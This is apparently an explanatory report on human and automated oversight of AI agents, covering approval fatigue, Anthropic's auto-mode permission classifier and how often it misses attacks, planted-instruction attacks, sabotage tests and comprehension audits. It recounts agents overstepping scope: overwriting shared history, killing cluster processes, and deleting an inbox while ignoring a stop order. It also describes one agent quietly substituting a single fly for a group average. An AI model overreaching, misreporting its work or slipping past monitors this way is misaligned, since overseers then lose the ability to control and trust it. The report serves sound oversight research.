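People can miss an agent's mistakes if they look only at its results. In a laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Its numbers fell within the accepted range. But when the researchers went through how it had got them, they found that it had used a single fly, which happened to be close to average, to represent the whole group.

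Agent records are valuable, but few people will read them in raw form. Drawing on earlier research, *From Review to Reuse* (2026) recommends giving an overview of the whole process, letting people open individual steps, and showing details selectively, because every extra detail takes attention. The overview is the difficult part because, if a language model writes it, the summary itself may not be faithful to what the agent did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking such summaries against the raw log of actions.

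A picture can sometimes replace a summary. On another task in the same laboratory, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall in turn, so, like the highlighted route in the maze, the plot lets people see at a glance whether something has gone badly wrong. But if the agent passes data between two programming languages that start counting from different numbers, every label can shift by one video frame while the plot still looks fine.

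### Auditors, developers and people contesting a decision

Nearly all of the experiments measure whether an explanation helps someone at the moment of decision. A defender of explanations can reply that this is the wrong test, because many of the people who need them need them after the decision. For example, an auditor looking into a complaint can spend an hour on a single application, which an officer with 200 to get through can't do. Haag had to leave out studies in which people received explanations after a task to help them learn, so the review provides no evidence about this kind of use.

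The reply is strongest for developers and auditors. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), developers of multi-agent systems described using audit logs and step-by-step traces to find out why a system had behaved unexpectedly. The biologists who caught the single-fly shortcut were in effect auditors, since they had a method to compare the agent's work against and time to do so. In a survey of software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 57.9% wanted lasting information or audit logs from agents, and 47.7% wanted more transparency about what agents do. They may not read these logs every day, but a log can still be worth keeping if people read it only when something breaks.

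The argument that explanations help people contest a decision is sensible but has less evidence behind it. In Haag's review, counterfactual explanations, which say what would have changed the outcome, had almost no effect (−0.02) on how accurately people made decisions. But they can show a refused applicant which fact to correct or dispute. Faithfulness matters even more for the applicant than for the officer, because an applicant who is given the wrong reason will waste the appeal arguing about it.

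*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts of agent systems and found that records of what an agent did were much easier to inspect than ways to undo or challenge its actions. Some systems may have such controls without making them public. Where a system lacks them, a log can show exactly how the agent made a mistake, but the person harmed still has to discover the error and prove it.

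## How well people and automated checks catch an agent's harmful actions

An approval prompt, unlike a log, lets a person stop a harmful action before it runs. Many AI oversight rules depend on this step, so it matters how many harmful actions people stop.

### What approval asks of a person

Suppose the bank's coding agent tries to run a script while fixing the postcode form, and the programmer gets an approval prompt that reads "python3 setup.py". To judge the request properly, the programmer has to know what the script does, which systems it can reach, whether the fix needs it and whether anyone could undo the result, but the prompt gives only the script's name.

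*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information (a few reports had both problems).

A better prompt would still leave the approver with a lot to do. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task would, while remembering the agent's plan and earlier actions and anticipating side effects. Even experienced developers struggle with this when the agent works in a programming language they don't know.

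People also decide quickly whether to approve an action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, 1,000 approvals would take more than two hours.

Refusing an action disrupts the work immediately, since the agent either stops or tries something else. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal, so the programmer may have to answer another prompt. Harm from a wrong approval is unlikely, would come later and may fall on somebody else, such as the bank's customers.

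Even a programmer who would have to repair all the damage could not check everything. If two actions in 1,000 are harmful and each would take ten hours to repair, it is worth spending up to 72 seconds checking each action (0.002 × 10 hours). But checking 1,000 actions for that long would take 20 hours.

### Why people approve too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The experiments on explanations often found this bias, and a recent trial suggests that agents can influence experts in a similar way. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out what caused a change in the data) to analyse a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The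 specialists, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

More than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. This shows that an agent can determine a person's decision even when the person remembers it as their own. It is not automation bias in the strict sense, because both options were defensible and following the agent was not a mistake.

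Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts in a row. The usual evidence for it is that Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because if only two actions in 1,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them.

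Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which is more telling, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Many people avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may come from tiredness or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a sign that the user wants the action approved automatically in future.

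In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to step in when it fails. But people stay in practice and keep track of what the system is doing by performing that routine work. As the automation improves and fails less often, the person becomes less prepared to step in.

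Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite developers who feel distant from the code they have to review, research that links heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These findings don't measure whether programmers catch fewer harmful commands after a year of supervising agents. The mechanism Bainbridge describes is convincing, but for coding agents it has much less direct evidence than approval fatigue does.

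### Rules that require a person who can't do the job

If people are poor overseers, a rule requiring human oversight could do harm as well as fail to help. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. Most research suggests that people can't do so reliably.

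Green also argues that these rules work as permissions. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions if people meaningfully review the results. If the reviewers can't catch the errors, the rule has made a flawed system acceptable without making it safer. It also gives the agency and the vendor someone junior to blame. At the bank, requiring an officer to sign every refusal might reassure a regulator about a badly built loan model, even if the officer signs 200 refusals a day and can't check each one carefully.

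Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green does not want to drop human oversight and let the algorithms run alone.

A reviewer who catches a few errors is better than none if everything else stays the same, but Green worries that the reviewer's presence stops people from asking whether the agency should use the system. The evidence in the 2021 article is about single predictions, such as a defendant's risk score. Agents that take hundreds of actions make the reviewer's job harder, but the demand to test oversight before relying on it seems right for them too.

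### How the automated check works

For coding agents, some of that testing took place in 2026, and Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. It calls this setting auto mode. As Anthropic described it in March, the check works in stages:

1. The software lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those later.
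2. A separate language model, the classifier, looks at the riskier actions, including most commands and web requests. It gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the verdict is to block, the classifier looks at the same action again and reasons about it before making a final decision.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user.

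The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't win approval by arguing for an action. It also doesn't receive the results of the actions, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate scanner checks the results and warns the agent if something looks suspicious.

Anthropic measured the errors on 10,000 real actions by its staff, 52 real cases of an agent going beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside.

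| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreach missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both looks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine missed cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had approved the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

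Auto mode became the default for new sessions on three of Anthropic's paid plans on 14 August. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start in auto mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. Users can switch back to approving actions by hand, and some actions, such as a command that would delete a critical folder, still bring up a prompt.

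### A test with 1,053 developers

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm and gave them a coding job in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

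The drop is the best available evidence that people who supervise coding agents develop approval fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click than the others from the start.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own code and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. That probably made them less careful than a programmer who could delete a real customer database. Anthropic also chose the commands, and its classifier may be unusually good at the obvious kind of danger. The test therefore doesn't show that programmers miss 86% of harmful actions in real work. But to match the classifier on commands like these, programmers on real projects would have to catch several times as many as the testers did.

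Suppose the bank's coding agents take 1,000 actions a day and two of them are harmful. The number that get through is two multiplied by the miss rate. If a person and the classifier both check every action and their errors are independent, the two miss rates multiply:

2 × 0.864 × 0.11 = 0.19

| Who checks | Miss rate | Harmful actions that get through each day |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 86.4% | 1.73 |
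| A person after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 1.90 |
| The classifier | 11% | 0.22 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 9.5% | 0.19 |
| Both, as in the test | 10.4% | 0.21 |

The classifier alone lets one harmful action through every four or five days. At the March false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would also block about four harmless actions a day, so most of its blocks would be mistakes. These mistakes are tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to do the job.

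Adding human review to auto mode barely helps. Auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the commands in the test, and people refused only six of those, or 5%. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so the two sets of errors were not quite independent. Some commands probably look harmless to both people and the classifier. For example, a script may hide its effects, or a vague request may seem to cover an action that the user never intended.

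The overlap could be worse in everyday use, because a programmer who knows that the classifier has already approved an action has less reason to read it. The testers had no reason to think that anything else was checking the commands.

### Whether auto mode reduces harm in real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. An action counted as seriously harmful if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

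This comparison is much weaker than the test with paid developers because it did not assign users to modes at random, and auto mode was still optional at the time. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where one would expect more serious accidents. Auto mode users may have given their agents longer and more ambitious jobs, which would bias the comparison the other way.

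The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and each had 50 seriously harmful ones, all flagged. If the system flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,100 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though seriously harmful sessions were equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't give the totals. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. The figures are compatible with auto mode being safer but are not strong evidence for it.

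Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes for review, and an agent that doesn't stop to ask is easier to sell for long jobs. But Anthropic also published the classifier's failures and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the system. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks that used planted instructions, ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar automatic check. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result. In a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, the classifier missed 12% of artificial attacks before Anthropic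 strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that it missed and wants more independent confirmation that it stops planted instructions. His example is a software package with instructions for the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download tool is malicious and steals whatever data it can reach. The command looks like ordinary setup work, so it is hard to see how any classifier would catch it.

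### Vague requests

An independent test from November 2026 found much higher error rates (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). The researchers gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They counted an action as out of scope if it affected anything outside the task's answer key.

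| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

At a miss rate of 54%, about one of the bank's two daily harmful actions would get through. None of the three checks was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one.

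In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, but the answer key allows it to delete only that user's own files, a limit the request doesn't mention. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the test, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. This made the test hard, because the checks had no access to those rules. Replacing the classifier with a stronger model did not reliably help.

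Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to specify what the agent could touch, and submitted the same actions again. The miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code and to between 20% and 26% for the other two products. None of the three blocked more than 3% of permitted actions. When the agents redid the whole tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

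The extra sentences came from the answer key, and a real user in a hurry may leave out the limit that matters. Still, writing a clear sentence at the start takes far less effort than giving 1,000 approvals. The result also shows that a person can contribute knowledge a classifier lacks. The programmer may know without thinking about it that some of the files belong to a colleague, but has little chance to use that knowledge when a prompt shows only a command.

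Yang and colleagues ran a version of the check with nine different models. When the request stated its limits, showing the classifier the results of earlier actions cut misses from 9% to 2%. Anthropic withholds those results to protect its classifier from planted instructions, so including them to reduce misses could make the classifier more vulnerable to such instructions.

### Alternatives to approving every step

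The most common proposal is to ask a person only about risky or irreversible actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for this using a simulated reviewer who tires, and finds that sending the reviewer more actions can make the system less safe. The paper does not test real people.

In Yan's experiment, seven of the 18 actions in a simulated day went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the seven. In another group, a model handled eight harmless actions by itself and referred the other ten to people for approval. Those ten included all seven that went too far, but people blocked only 54% of the seven.

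A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and they blocked about 40% of the overreach. People in all three groups felt highly in control.

The experiment used an imaginary day and mild examples of overreach. Many participants may have thought that calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved, was simply helpful. Eighteen prompts are also too few to cause much fatigue, so the experiment can't show the main benefit of asking less often. Participants did much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, perhaps partly because the prompts described each action in plain language, but the participants and actions were also different.

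It therefore matters whether the classifier blocks an action or passes it to a person. Suppose the bank's classifier referred every action it would otherwise have blocked to the programmer. With only about six prompts a day, the programmer would not be tired, so the early-session refusal rate of 17% might apply. About 1.70 of the day's two harmful actions would then get through, compared with 0.22 if the classifier blocked them. Even if the programmer refused 54% of them, as in Yan's experiment, one a day would get through. Referring an action makes sense mainly when the person has information that the classifier lacks, and the prompt should then include the reason the classifier flagged the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could undo the action.

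In batch review, the agent finishes a unit of work and then a person reviews all the changes together. Programmers have long reviewed each other's code this way, and it works well for the postcode fix as long as the changes stay in the project folder until someone has read them. It comes too late to stop an email that the agent has already sent to a customer.

Live monitoring has a similar limit. A programmer watching can interrupt a long job that is going wrong, and experienced users interrupt more often, but nobody can react in time to a single destructive command. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster, and auto mode blocked the command before it ran.

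Agents can also stop and ask, as Claude Code often does, but an agent told to ask may not do so. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A limit in the surrounding software holds even if the model ignores its instructions.

For this reason, Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage. The bank could give its agent a test database of invented customers and no password for the real one. Then a harmful command that every check missed would have little to destroy or steal. This is less convenient, because someone has to set up access again whenever the agent needs something new. An agent can also do more than it was asked to while staying within its permissions. If it is allowed to edit the loan form to fix the postcode bug, it may also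 be able to change the questions about income.

Researchers, companies and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 combined several of these methods in a principle on human oversight. The principle is that people should make decisions at defined points, which depend on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. They can use approval, live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems, and can relax the approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable.

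Showing that an agent rarely causes harm takes a lot of evidence. If an agent takes n actions and none is harmful, a standard rule of thumb puts its true rate of harm below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A bank that wanted to show a rate below one in 10,000 would need about 30,000 harmless actions, and someone would have to check them well enough to know that they were harmless. Before an agent gets more authority, Zhu and Cai also want evidence that people can detect failures and recover from them. They warn that having a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control.

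### Better support for people or fewer prompts

Mitchell and colleagues think developers should treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of agents. They propose that overseers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes approval, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. Under their proposal, employers would give overseers breaks, rotate them between tasks, stop rewarding them for the volume of work they approve, and make sure that the person who approves an action doesn't benefit from it.

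Mitchell and colleagues' most useful proposal may be to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the overseer catches them. Anthropic's test with 1,053 developers did essentially this, and a bank could do the same with its own staff. If the staff miss most of the planted errors, the bank knows its approval step isn't working. Planted errors might also keep people alert, since a reviewer who expects two harmful actions in 1,000 has little reason to look hard. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse, and that people may dislike tools that slow them down.

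Supporters of automated checks can reply that better support for human reviewers would have to raise the catch rate on Anthropic's planted commands from 14% to 89% just to match the classifier. Mitchell and colleagues give no evidence that breaks or reflective questions could do that. A classifier also doesn't get tired, and in the test it blocked as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on.

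Mitchell and colleagues have two good answers. The first is that automation may make the remaining human role harder, as Bainbridge predicted. Auto mode returns control to the user after repeated blocks, when something unusual is happening and the user may not have looked at the agent's work for hours. The second is that if developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work during training, agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as a confident summary that is easy to skim.

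The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for things that don't need judgement, and want to save people's attention for the decisions that do. Anthropic still recommends human review where the stakes are high. They disagree mainly about whether a person should remain the main safeguard against an agent's everyday mistakes, and the case for automation is stronger on that question. A person who sees hundreds of approval prompts a day is bad at catching harmful actions, and small improvements to the prompts are unlikely to change that.

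But this holds only if the automated check works. Codex's check approved 93% of the out-of-scope actions in its test. The paid developers missed a smaller share in theirs, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. A company should test the check it plans to use on its own kind of work, including vague requests. Its programmers' time is better spent stating what the agent may touch, reading the plan, deciding whether to allow the few actions that can't be undone, and reviewing the finished changes.

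## Oversight of AI development that AI systems carry out

If the coding agent breaks the bank's loan form, a programmer can repair it by changing a few lines. A mistake in building the loan model is harder to undo. Suppose the agent prepares the training data and labels as defaults all the loans that borrowers are still repaying. The model learns from those labels to refuse good applicants, and nobody could find the error by looking through its 12,301 parameters. Someone has to find and correct the bad labels, then train the model again.

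Frontier models can pick up flaws in the same way, with far worse consequences. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these flaws enter before release, that removing them requires retraining, and that they may never be detected. Companies also use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a check at release comes too late to catch flaws before the models are in use.

People can't read everything either. At Anthropic, where human review had already become a bottleneck, an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed code change before it is merged. When the company ran this reviewer on old code, it found the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is useful, since engineers had missed those bugs, but it would have missed the other two-thirds, and using it means that one AI system is checking another. Bodkin and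 colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known as roon, who wrote that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read the first one's output. By roon's account, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

### Metrics for automation and oversight

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Much of the proposal concerns what they call the oversight gap:

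oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can widen or narrow this gap. AI produces more code and experiments to check, and if each new model is a bigger step, each mistake matters more. But AI can also free researchers to spend more time checking, and it leaves detailed logs of its work. The two quantities have no common unit, so the formula is mostly a way to organise the evidence. The table groups the metrics by their main use, though several have more than one.

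| What the metrics track | Metrics |
|---|---|
| How far AI automates development, and how fast AI improves | Scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; computing needed to reach a given performance; staff surveys; number of researchers; how the company divides its computing; computing's share of research spending |
| How much oversight development needs | Tests for misbehaviour; real attempts by AI to subvert research; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; lists of what AI may do without approval |
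| How much oversight it gets, or could get | Tests with planted sabotage; how researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, sorted by how closely people checked it |

The defect metric comes closest to measuring the gap. A company would sample AI-written changes, record what kind of review each one had, and count the faults found later. If 2% of the reviewed changes and 6% of the unreviewed ones turned out to be faulty, review would seem to be helping. If both rates were 6%, it might be doing nothing. But the company would have to compare similar changes, because people probably review the riskiest ones most.

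In a sabotage test, a company tells an AI system to undermine experiments in a copy of the company's research environment, then counts how many attempts the company's oversight catches. This shows whether the company could catch sabotage, but not how often a model would try it unprompted.

Most of the metrics only show automation that has already happened, and they may change very little at the most important moment. If people still did the last 5% of the work, that work would limit how much development could speed up (Amdahl's law). Automating it would remove the limit but raise the measured share of automation by only five percentage points.

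Companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues therefore want third parties to corroborate the data. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive data, such as how a company uses its computing power.

### What companies publish and leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on their own AI development in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. OpenAI's figures cover the use of agents, the number of experiments, how often agents succeed, and how often people intervene. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day at public prices,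 and the top tenth of researchers by usage were each using more than $7,000.

Neither company reports whether its staff understand what the agents produce. The closest substitute is how often people intervene, but someone may intervene because they understood the code or just because they saw a test fail. Bodkin and colleagues also note that neither company has said what value of any metric would make it slow down.

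Outsiders can check only part of the evidence about AI development that AI systems carry out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see, which is better than relying on the company's word alone.

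### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues, writing in October 2026, propose to test understanding directly. A comprehension audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors spend about two weeks learning the company's systems, then follow its code changes, experiments and planned releases.
2. They choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to the way the company trains its models. Whoever directed the work answers for all of it, however much of it AI did. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a jump in output with fewer review comments.
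3. They study the code and records without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.
4. For perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find a file but not to answer a question. At least one person has to be able to answer on each important point.
5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for filling the gaps, or a failure.
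6. After a failure, the team stops developing the contribution, and the company holds back any release that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force in the meantime.

The team needs to understand the design, the code and the process thoroughly, and to know the results well. It does not have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what the field already knows.

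In one invented example, a team has built a tool that trains many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the tool, people reviewed every change, and all its automatic tests passed. The team explains the design well until an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early. The team leader says the tool excludes it, but the code fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could be selected as the best. Nobody in the room knows whether that has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

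A company could learn a lot from a fairly small number of audits. If a share f of contributions would fail, and the auditors pick n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits.

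### Evidence that people understand less

To see whether human attention is falling, Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that do AI research and development. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. They identified AI-written changes by traces such as a coding tool's signature. By the last quarter, 17% of proposed changes had such a trace. The true share was probably higher, because many tools don't leave one.

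| Measure | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code submitted per quarter by the median regular contributor | 6,260 lines | 17,720 lines |
| Merged changes that another person reviewed, no AI detected | About 78% | About 79% |
| The same, for accounts that merge hundreds of changes a quarter | About 50% | Under 30% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, no AI detected | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, AI detected | No data | 1.4 |

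The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower than for other changes, but weighting repositories by their number of active contributors removes this gap. The low rate for the high-volume accounts also partly reflects new repositories joining the sample. Among repositories active throughout, the rate was about 40%.

The fall in comments per line is clearer, but it doesn't mean that reviewers are doing less. Comments per line fell to between 36% and 46% of their old level, while the median contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying these gives between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments as before. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different groups of people, but it suggests that reviewers make about as many comments as they used to, spread over nearly three times as much code.

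Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code is cleaner. It could also contain more machine-generated filler, since the study counted generated files. The study did not count comments from AI reviewers. Comments on code with no detected AI fell almost as much, perhaps because AI had written some of that code too. The data are good evidence that human attention per line has dropped, but they don't measure how much people understand, and practices inside frontier companies may be quite different.

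*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence about understanding. In this randomised study, developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI assistance. Those who used AI were worse at explaining the concepts, reading code and debugging, and on average they didn't save a significant amount of time. Reading and debugging are the skills a person needs to check an agent's work. The study tested people learning something new, so it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have. But AI research constantly produces new tools and methods, so even its experts are often beginners with the latest ones.

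### Whether the audits would work

The time audits take is not a strong objection to them. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150 hours, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. Most of the staff time would go to the 22 meetings, each of which would take four people 90 minutes. The company would lose more from a failed audit that delayed an important release.

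That delay also gives people a reason to cheat. A team could study its own code the night before or quietly get answers from an AI system. The short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and the proposal forbids punishing anyone for a gap in understanding. But any company would find it hard to keep that promise in spirit when everyone knows whose team delayed the launch. Auditors also have an incentive to be lenient if the company pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection is a law requiring outside audits by an auditor the company can't choose.

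Cramming before an audit has some value, because the team comes to understand its code better. In a 1996 experiment, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Audits might therefore help even teams that the auditors never visit.

Understanding may not be the right thing to test. In another invented example, an engineer reruns a test after a strange result, reports the second result, and can't justify excluding the first. The team passes because the engineer understands what happened and can discuss the mistake. Bodkin and colleagues want to separate errors of judgement from failures to understand. That makes sense for a measurement, but it means flawed work can pass. People can also understand a training method perfectly without knowing what a model has learned from it.

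Bodkin and colleagues argue that people still need to understand the code, even if AI reviewers catch bugs that people miss, because nobody has yet shown that AI review is adequate by itself. This is a good reason to keep human understanding for now, though AI review could one day be shown to be adequate.

No company has tried the audits. If the planned pilot found no gaps, that could mean that the staff understood everything or that the audit was too easy, and its results wouldn't show which. Auditing some work that people had written mostly by hand would at least give a baseline.

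### Thresholds for automated research

Other proposals limit the development work itself. In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that AI systems should copy or improve themselves only if people explicitly approve it and take part. Companies can arguably meet this condition today, because people still approve the major steps. Bodkin and colleagues think approval means nothing without understanding, and a rule is certainly weak if a tired researcher can satisfy it with one click.

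The main laboratories set their own limits in their safety frameworks. Chan and colleagues described the thresholds for automated research as they stood in March 2026:

| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | AI helps each researcher as much as an excellent mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
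| Google DeepMind | AI could significantly accelerate AI development, which calls for high security |

It is hard to tell when a model has crossed one of these thresholds. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But even with internal data, METR could say only that it was plausible those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which suggests that the threshold gives little clear warning.

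Bodkin and colleagues also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Many doubted that anyone could define good limits for it, and one said that more concrete limits are less closely related to the danger they are meant to prevent. For example, it is easy to check whether AI writes 80% of a company's code, but Anthropic passed that point without runaway progress. It matters more whether a model could set off runaway progress, and nobody has a test for that.

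Vague thresholds can still be useful if crossing one triggers more testing or an outside review, because a false alarm then does fairly little harm. They are much less suitable for deciding when a company has to stop development.

### Proposals to slow development

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a group of agents like those could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

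The plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to do this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

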